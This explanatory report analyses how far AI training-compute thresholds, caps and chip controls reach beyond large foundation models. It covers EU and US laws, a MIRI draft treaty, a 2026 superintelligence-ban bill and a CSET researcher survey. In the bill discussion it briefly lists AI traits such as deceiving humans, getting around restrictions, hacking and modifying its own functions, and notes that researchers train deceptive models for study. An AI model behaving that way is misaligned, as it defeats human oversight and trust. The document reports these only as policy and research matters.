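# How far limits on AI training compute reach beyond large foundation models

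## Training compute and the kinds of control that use it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union and several US states now use it in law as a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, a model is likely to be. Some researchers want to go further and forbid training runs above a certain size. A small number of companies carry out the largest runs. Most AI researchers work on a far smaller scale, on robots, proteins, medical images or the theory of learning, and people disagree about how much of that work such rules would affect.

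### What training costs

A modern AI model is a neural network: a long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output missed, and nudges the parameters so that the next miss is smaller. Each multiplication or addition on numbers with a decimal point is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros, and 10^24 is ten times as much. (Chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for speed, meaning FLOP per second, which causes a good deal of muddle.)

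For language models of the usual design, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the output and four to work out the correction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include several worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A law that counted only parameters would have ranked the first model above the second, even though the second took more compute to train.

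Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and normally the largest stage, produces a base model with general abilities. Post-training adapts that base model to a task or a style of behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples). A foundation model is a base model that learns from broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

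Training a foundation model takes far more compute than adapting or using one. Pretraining a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A research group that downloads the model and fine-tunes all of it on 100 million tokens of its own data uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 20,000 times less. Generating a thousand tokens of text with the finished model takes about 10^13 FLOP and involves no training. The fine-tuning group still depends on the compute used for pretraining. Compute that others used earlier to train a model that a project builds on is the project's upstream compute.

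### From chips to FLOP

Most researchers know their budgets in chips and hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and it converts to FLOP only if one knows which chip it was and how hard it worked. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Its predecessor, the A100, manages about 3.1 × 10^14. No real run keeps up the top speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share that a run does achieve is its utilisation, often around 40%. So:

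FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a university group has 16 H100s. At full speed they do 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second between them, so 10^22 FLOP takes 625,000 seconds, or about a week. At 40% utilisation it takes about 18 days. Larger amounts scale in proportion:

| Training compute (FLOP) | A100-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
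|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22,000 | 18 days |
| 10^23 | 220,000 | 6 months |
| 10^24 | 2.2 million | 5 years |
| 10^25 | 22 million | 50 years |
| 10^26 | 220 million | 500 years |

These figures are rough, and they depend on utilisation and number format. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its examples, which gives about 10^23 FLOP for 200,000 A100-hours. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Because the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, a developer who switches to 8-bit can accumulate FLOP twice as fast on the same chips. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value. An error of that size changes little for most projects, because the legal thresholds are factors of ten or a hundred apart.

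Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. For its upper threshold, the Commission counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission does not count tests of the finished model or failed experiments that only taught the staff something. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, warns that the measure is becoming less clear. Capability used to come mainly from pretraining, but developers now get more of it from synthetic data and from letting a model reason at length when someone uses it, which takes compute after training is over.

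### Thresholds, caps and chip controls

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base the case for regulating AI through compute on the hardware. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and a few firms dominate the main steps of making the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute correlates with a model's capability and risk, and that regulators can quantify it. They see it as a way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins.

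Three sorts of control come out of this, and they do quite different things to a researcher.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. A developer that meets these duties may train the model, and may train one ten times larger the next year.

A compute cap is an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. Caps have so far only been proposed, for example in a draft international agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cap could be a legal prohibition, but Sastry and colleagues also discuss building one into the hardware by limiting how chips can connect to each other, so that nobody can join enough of them for a very large run.

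A chip control restricts who may buy, rent or operate advanced AI chips, whatever they run on them. US export rules are the best-known example. A blocked shipment is as much of a problem for a weather laboratory as for a chatbot company. Sastry and colleagues advise policymakers to exclude small-scale AI computing from compute governance. This is simple with a threshold but harder with a chip control, because an exporter can't tell from a chip what the buyer will train on it.

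Evidence about one of these controls often does not apply to another. For example, a researcher who cannot get H100s because of export rules learns very little from that about how a 10^25 FLOP threshold would affect their work.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU uses two training-compute figures in applying its AI Act. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" if its training used more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers who put such a model on the EU market must document it, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind courts.

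The second half of that test matters a great deal for researchers outside language modelling. The Commission's examples include a model for playing chess or video games and a model of weather patterns, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Both used ten times the lower figure, but they are out of scope because they do only a narrow set of tasks. A speech transcriber trained with the same compute is also out of scope, even though it produces text. The Commission also raised the lower figure after a public consultation. Several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, and it decided that these were research models from academic groups and non-profits and did not represent what the Act should cover.

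The Act's definition also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. But uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, so a research group that trains and releases a large language model may still come into scope. If the licence is genuinely open, the group would still need the copyright policy and the data summary but could skip most of the documentation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

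The higher EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Models released under an open licence are not exempt from these duties. The developer can contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

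US states have settled on a figure ten times higher. California was first, with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a short report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

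Other states have adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold but attached different duties to it. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) has applied to frontier developers since 1 October 2026. It requires them to respect whistleblower protections, and large ones must also set up internal channels for reporting risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law is the first to require independent outside audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In New York, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing or running a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's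 costs. It exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, but this makes little practical difference to them because those 16 H100s would need five centuries to perform 10^26 FLOP.

None of these laws limits how much compute anyone may use for training. New York's filing rule comes closest, and a developer satisfies it with paperwork and a fee. (The US federal government once had a reporting threshold as well, with a lower figure for models of biological data, but has since revoked it.)

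In the EU, a group that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that means using over 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning. The Commission thinks few modifications are that large at present. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a natural reading, this excludes a laboratory that fine-tunes another company's frontier model, but that reading is open to dispute because another clause adds later fine-tuning to the compute of the original run.

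The number of models above a fixed threshold is rising quickly because the largest training runs are growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, including two above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, counting a base model and its post-trained versions as one. If the law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning would expect it to cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues recommend a similar number, using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its 10^25 threshold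 when technical progress makes that necessary. Even if the Commission never adjusted it, a group that trains at 10^22 FLOP today would be at a thousandth of the threshold.

### Direct and indirect effects

A control directly affects a project if the project itself is large enough for a threshold or cap to apply. Anyone who knows the project's chips, hours and utilisation can check this using the formula above and the legal definition of the models in scope.

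A compute limit indirectly affects a project below it when the project loses chips or a base model that it would otherwise have used. For example, suppose a robotics group uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune a freely available model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the group's own run, which uses one ten-thousandth of that amount, but would make training the base model illegal. If the developer had already released the model when the cap took effect, the group could keep using it and would miss only its successors. Otherwise, the group would have to start from a weaker model.

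Thresholds can also have indirect effects, though weaker ones. Kumar and Manning note that legal duties might make companies less willing to release models that fall in scope, which would leave other developers unable to build on them. The effects of chip controls on small projects are almost all indirect, because the controls apply to hardware and have no training-size threshold for a project to stay under.

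Indirect effects are much harder to measure than direct ones. A paper's hardware list shows what its authors had, but estimating what they would have used without the control requires a survey or a guess.

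## Three views of what compute controls should reach

People disagree about whether limits on training compute are too narrow, sensibly narrow or dangerously broad. Some critics argue that the limits miss most AI research and so give governments little influence over the field. Many supporters agree that the limits miss most research, but say this is intentional. Other critics expect the harm to extend well beyond the big AI companies, to hospitals, laboratories and anyone else who would have used the models that the limits kept those companies from building.

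### Compute as a weak lever

In 2023 Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in The Hill that American policymakers were overrating compute. Musser's opinion article, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, criticized two policies. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, largely to hold back Chinese AI. Three months later a government task force had proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for American researchers, with computing as its largest expense. Both policies were based on the assumption that AI research needs chips more than anything else.

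Musser traced the assumption to familiar charts that show the compute behind leading AI models rising steeply year after year. Most of these charts draw on a single database of "notable" models, and about 75% of its 25 latest entries with compute figures were language models. Musser pointed out that the share of AI researchers who work on language modelling is certainly lower than that, so the charts show rapid growth in one branch of AI and reveal little about the needs of the rest. A CSET survey of more than 400 US researchers supported this point, since those who had changed their research plans did so more often for lack of data or talent than for lack of compute.

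The sample is small (about 19 models out of 25), and Musser gives no figure for the share of researchers who work on language. Still, hardly anyone in 2023 would have estimated that share at three in four. A bigger problem is that the comparison counts each model once, however many people use it. A vision researcher who never trains a language model may build on one every day, and would then be affected by a limit on language models even though Musser's comparison treats them as beyond its reach.

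CSET made the same case when it announced a talk by Musser, writing that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". It gave two reasons besides the shortage of talent. One was that many AI applications have to work in constrained environments, where interventions aimed at compute make no difference. (Software on a small drone, for instance, has to fit the drone's chip and battery, whatever happens to data centres.) The other was that growth in the compute needs of the largest models was slowing. This claim now looks wrong, given how fast Kumar and Manning expect the number of very large models to grow.

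Whether compute is a weak policy tool depends on the policy's goal. Musser wanted to help AI research broadly, and recommended education, more visas for skilled immigrants, and funding for neglected subjects such as AI safety, which by one estimate made up only 2% of AI research. Buying or blocking hardware is poorly suited to those aims. But someone mainly worried about what Musser calls "a few important but anomalous language models" can accept every number in the article and still want to control compute.

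Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, and Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raise an objection that applies to safety rules as well. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), they argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a huge one that never leaves the laboratory. They compare a heavy pick-up truck that a careful driver takes down a city street at 10 miles an hour with a fleet of small Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The truck has more power, but the Fiats are more dangerous. Traffic law deals with this by setting the same speed limits and licensing rules for both.

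Frazier and Reddie's examples of harm from small models are mostly everyday ones, such as bias, unreliable answers, invented facts and disinformation. A medical model trained mainly on English-language literature from North American hospitals may fail when a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it to analyse patient records, because the records look so different from its training data. Nobody could predict that failure from the amount of compute used in training. Frazier and Reddie propose that developers disclose what their training data covers, where it came from, how old it is and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body like the one that gives American video games their age ratings, or a government centre, could then rate models for particular uses.

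They still accept compute as a rough proxy for capability, particularly in areas such as autonomous scientific discovery and the design of biological systems, and they would let a high figure trigger a closer look at a model's data and intended use. So their case is strongest against a government that treats compute thresholds as its whole AI policy. The EU doesn't do this, since the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, which apply to small models too.

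Regulation by context would not spare small research groups either, at least once their work came into use. A team with a modest diagnostic model would fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but rules on medical AI could require a lot of paperwork from it. Anyone who objects that compute thresholds miss most projects is in effect asking for rules that cover more of them.

### Missing most research on purpose

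Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on properties of the hardware, two of which affect how small a project a government can hope to control. Large concentrations of chips are detectable. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can deny them to a particular user, which nobody can do with an algorithm once it is public.

Both properties get weaker as projects get smaller. A cluster of 20,000 chips needs a large building, cooling and its own connection to the power grid, and its owner had to buy the chips from someone. A graphics card under a student's desk needs none of that, and the student may have bought it second-hand. A regulator who wanted to watch every small project would have to look inside millions of ordinary computers, which would seriously invade privacy and be unlikely to find everything. Limiting the policy to the largest projects is easier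 on academics and is the only version likely to work.

Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed compute governance could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. They also see uses for it that restrict nobody. Governments can use it to find out who is building what, and to steer chips towards work they want more of, including academic research. The second use is the idea behind the National AI Research Resource, so the same theory can justify providing compute to universities as well as limiting how much companies get.

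On this view, the right test of a threshold is whether it identifies the models that might cause severe harm. A rule that covers 10 to 20 models, the number Erben and colleagues recommend, is working as intended even if tens of thousands of AI papers published that year describe work far below the threshold.

The main weakness of narrow controls is that danger may not stay limited to the models trained with the most compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a small specialised model could have dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. Supporters of narrow controls can respond by proposing other tools for these cases or by broadening the compute controls.

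### The draft international agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, proposed broader controls. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to build it safely, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until somebody knows how, which may take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly all other countries would join.

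The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and the coalition monitors them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring.

These figures are low by the standards of existing law. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's, and crossing those thresholds only triggers paperwork and testing requirements. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download and adapt both models. The treaty would have forbidden training them, although people could continue to use existing models. The drafters chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because a 10^24 FLOP run will produce a more capable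 model in a few years than it does today.

The monitored range would include some academic work. The European Commission excluded some research models when it raised its lower threshold. Under the treaty, any of those models above 10^22 FLOP would have needed permission in advance.

To be permitted, these medium-sized runs would also have to use only approved techniques, for example from a whitelist. Inspectors would check for new algorithms, because one would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This might be a small burden for a company that wants to retrain a translation system, but it would stop machine-learning researchers from trying out new techniques at this scale.

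The draft's separate rule on hardware reaches smaller users of compute. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Suppose a university department has 100 H100s that its students share. A student who uses one chip for a month at 40% utilisation can run about 10^21 operations, a tenth of the amount that requires approval. If every student works this way, the department never needs permission for a training run. It still has to keep its chips in a monitored building, because the hardware rule depends on how many chips are in one place and not on what anyone trains with them.

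Article VIII of the draft restricts research itself, because a cap on compute holds back only one source of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve, so capabilities would still advance under a cap alone. They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but that they see no way to avoid it.

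The draft aims to keep its restrictions as narrow as possible, stopping work on more capable general models while permitting safe, narrow ones. It makes explicit exceptions for specific applications, with self-driving cars as the main example. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, and suggests that verification can rely largely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The stated hope is for negligible side effects outside AI, but the draft concedes that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

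That concession matters for anyone in robotics or computer vision. The exceptions protect applications, but much research in these fields is on methods that could serve many applications. A more efficient way to train a robot might also work for a chatbot. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which at the time looked like a narrow application. An official deciding which research "advances toward" superintelligence would have had a hard time classifying that paper.

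Scher and colleagues also want to spare ordinary AI work, but they give up part of that aim to make the cap last. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, a figure they use repeatedly, may find this worthwhile. They themselves list forgone benefits from AI among the drawbacks. But their cap is a different policy from a threshold that only a few companies ever meet, so evidence that such a threshold leaves most researchers alone doesn't apply to their cap.

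### Costs beyond the limit

Critics who expect wide effects usually point to science and medicine. Frazier and Reddie argue that thresholds miss harmful small models, and also that strict thresholds could stifle climate modelling, materials science and public health, where large models might do a lot of good at little risk. A threshold could have both faults. But the second criticism is weak as a description of current law, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out single-purpose weather models and the US state laws apply only to foundation models. It would be stronger against a cap that applied regardless of a model's purpose.

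A bill in the US Congress has prompted the most detailed versions of this view. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill aims to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Critics responded the same day, with few details available. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. In a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promised to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. They also promised to pause "advanced AI development", without defining "advanced", until a new federal agency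 had rules in place.

Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". In the ITIF (2026) statement, he said more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. By his reasoning, the bill would hurt far more people than those who train large models, because many others could benefit from using them.

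In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one of several years, and calls for an AI agency. But he opposes a permanent American ban on "all research into superhuman AI", which he considers too broad and sure to leave the country behind. He prefers a formula by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could proceed with more powerful systems once they had satisfied an independent authority that those systems were safe.

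Marcus also reproduced a post on X, with 309,000 views at that point, claiming that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. The bill that the sponsors introduced on 23 September would not do that. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

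The sponsors had also narrowed the definition of superintelligence. The ban now covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier summary had said "match or exceed". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison, that several employees of leading AI companies support it, and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

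The 10^25 figure weakens Castro's argument less than it weakens the post on X. The pause would not directly affect a group that trains a protein model with 10^22 FLOP. But Castro was talking about what people could do with more capable systems, and the pause would delay the next general-purpose models for everyone, including protein researchers. Stan reports that it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that afterwards any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter. The loss to medicine and science would depend on how long the delay lasted and how much their work relies on the newest large models. The ITIF statement gives no estimate of either.

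The 10^25 figure applies only to the pause. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, is about another part of the bill, which has little to do with compute. That part would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it. Others, according to Reason and Roll Call, are the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

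Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the listed traits. Schlangen's reading is hard to fault, because if the sponsors are right about current models, their bill would prohibit those models immediately, whatever happens with the pause. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

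Schlangen is writing about frontier laboratories, but the wording he describes could reach far beyond them. The traits are abilities, and a system of any size can have them. Some safety researchers train small models to deceive people so they can study how deception arises and how to detect it. A biology group might have a modest model that helps design proteins, including harmful ones. The word "possess" could widen that reach even more, because thousands of research groups keep copies of released language models on their own machines. If one of those models can deceive people or write good AI research code, every group with a copy possesses a prohibited system.

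A court might read the list more narrowly. The definition covers traits that could lead to superintelligence, and a judge could decide that a toy model trained to bluff at cards never will. But a researcher who faces up to 20 years in prison for a reckless mistake would probably not want to rely on that reading. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. A short bill built around the first trait would drop much of the rest, but it would still need to define automating AI research, since small academic groups have worked for many years on software that designs neural networks.

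Critics of the bill are right that it could affect many people who never train a large model. Most of that breadth comes from the list of traits. Comparatively little comes from the compute figure, which affects small projects only indirectly. Similarly, the MIRI draft's hardware rule and research restrictions reach many groups that its 10^24 FLOP cap would not. People who cite either proposal as proof that compute limits are sweeping or harmless need to say which clause they mean.

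### The facts that divide the views

Musser describes AI research in nearly the same way as Sastry and colleagues. A small number of projects, most of them language models, use enormous amounts of compute, and the great majority of researchers use far less. Musser concludes that controlling compute is a poor way to shape the field, while Sastry and colleagues conclude that it is a good way to govern the few projects that might be most dangerous, with little burden on everyone else. Counting researchers or papers can't settle who is right, because they want different things from the policy. Frazier and Reddie disagree with Sastry and colleagues on a separate question, how much of the harm from AI will come from the largest models.

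However, this picture may be wrong or out of date, and counting researchers would help to check it. Musser's remark that language modellers are a minority dates from 2023. If a large share of AI researchers now train or adapt foundation models, controls on those models concern much more of the field, and both Musser's complaint and the supporters' reassurance are weaker.

A second uncertainty is how much compute projects other than large foundation models need. A robotics project at 10^20 FLOP could grow a thousandfold and stay below the MIRI cap, though it would then be in the monitored range. A project already at 10^23 FLOP could grow much less before reaching the cap.

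Whether claims like Castro's hold depends on how much smaller projects rely on large models that other people trained. A biologist who trains a model from scratch on protein data would lose little from a pause on chatbots beyond access to a better assistant, but a robotics group that fine-tunes a released model could lose much more.

Another question is whether the research that a limit leaves alone can replace the progress that the limit prevents. If small-scale work on algorithms can make up for missing compute, critics of a cap have less reason to fear for medicine and science. But the same work could also lead to the systems that supporters of the cap want to prevent, which would put them under pressure to restrict it, as Scher and colleagues propose.

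## What surveyed researchers use and lack

Musser's argument relied on what is probably still the broadest survey of how much compute American AI researchers use and whether they run short of it. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), including Musser, presented them again in *Resource Democratization* at AAAI, a large academic AI conference. They conclude that a shortage of skilled people holds back most researchers more than a lack of chips does, and that the compute problems of large foundation models affect only "a small minority of AI researchers". The first claim holds up fairly well, but the second depends on what "affect" means, because most respondents had changed a project at some point for lack of compute.

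### The people who answered

For its survey, CSET listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most were academics, so CSET added 3,894 industry contacts from LinkedIn who had AI-related job titles or did technical work at one of 46 AI start-ups. CSET sent most of the invitations in June 2022. In all, 410 people finished the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who finished, 67% worked at universities, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

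Respondents could name more than one field, and 151 named computer vision, 143 language processing, 80 reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 72 robotics and 160 "other". Musser's article gave no figure for the share of researchers who work on language, but these counts put it at roughly 27% to 35% of respondents, depending on whether the total includes partial responses. Training language models is only one part of language processing, so the counts support Musser's claim that far fewer than three in four researchers do it.

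The main results compare universities with companies, and heavy users of compute with light ones. They include no separate figures for robotics, except that a larger share of academics than of industry respondents worked in it. A percentage based on the 72 roboticists would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, even if they were a random sample of people in the field.

The list also left out many people whom compute controls might reach. Gelles and Kinoshita explain in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that they wanted to survey the core group of people who study and build AI, and so may have missed those who use it in other fields. A biologist who trains protein models and publishes in biology journals would not have received an invitation. The list also excluded people outside the United States unless they had recently left a US institution.

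### Talent, data and compute

CSET asked respondents to think of the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

The wording of the questions favours talent over compute. Nearly all research needs specialised knowledge, so it is a little surprising that 10% of respondents didn't say so. The compute question was about *large* amounts, so someone whose project would have failed without four GPUs could reasonably have answered no. Given that wording, 52% answering yes is quite high.

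Respondents also said what they would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled. This question is more useful because they had to choose. Of those surveyed, 52% would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

CSET also asked respondents how often, over the past two years, they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or researchers. Fifty-seven percent had rejected a project for lack of compute, and 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

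Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Lack of data was again the most common reason for revising projects, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between lack of compute and lack of people. Musser's summary that researchers change their plans more often for lack of talent or data than for lack of compute therefore fits rejected and abandoned projects better than revised ones.

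A team that scales down a project, by training a smaller model than it wanted or running fewer comparisons, might then struggle to publish. One respondent complained that journals and conferences often reject papers for limited experiments "which were in fact limited because of a lack of compute".

Respondents expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress in AI, 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share who strongly agreed rose from 31% to 53%. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 report, quotes CSET's caution that researchers may simply prefer progress that needs their own ingenuity. These answers are weak evidence about what will drive AI, and they don't directly measure how many researchers a limit would affect.

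The surveyed researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about having enough of it in future, especially if they were academics. They were also more likely to have changed a project for lack of compute. This suggests that the researchers with the fewest chips don't necessarily feel the shortage most.

### From GPU-hours to FLOP

A worried researcher may still be far below a legal compute threshold. To check this, one can compare the threshold with the GPU-hours that 332 respondents reported for their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. The two highest answer options were 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours and more than 500,000. So few respondents chose these that Gelles and colleagues combined them in their analysis.

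Converting the hours to FLOP requires a guess about the chips. The A100 was among the best that a respondent could have used. Many had something slower, such as the RTX 3090, a desktop card with a top speed of about 7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, according to Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*. At 40% utilisation, the boundaries between CSET's answers work out as follows:

| GPU-hours | FLOP on RTX 3090s | FLOP on A100s |
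|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^19 |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| 500,000 | 5 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

Everyone below the top two groups had used at most 50,000 GPU-hours. Even on A100s, that is about 450 times less than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 4,500 times less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the US state laws. These respondents could have used a hundred times more compute and still had no duties under the EU or state rules.

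A project that used 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours could have crossed the EU's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP if it ran for more than about 224,000 hours on A100s. On RTX 3090s, even 500,000 hours would have been too few. With either GPU, the project would have stayed well below 10^25 FLOP.

The group above 500,000 hours has no upper limit, so its members could have used any amount beyond that. They would have needed 2.2 million A100-hours to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the MIRI draft treaty, and 22 million to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Probably none of them had reached the EU threshold, since GPT-4, generally thought to be the first model above it, came out in March 2023.

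The comparison overstates how close these projects came to the legal thresholds, because the thresholds apply to the compute used for a single model. Respondents reported total compute for a whole project, which could include dozens of training runs and many failures.

The MIRI draft would have required approval for smaller training runs, starting at 10^22 FLOP, or 22,000 A100-hours. A researcher who had used 40,000 hours could therefore have needed permission if most of them went on a single run.

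CSET found that academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours, although the academics had paid less. But an A100 can do more than four times as much computation per hour as an RTX 3090, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower chips. Even with equal hours, industry researchers could have used four times as many FLOP. That difference wouldn't matter for a threshold hundreds of times higher, but it could greatly affect what each group is able to study.

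### How small is the minority?

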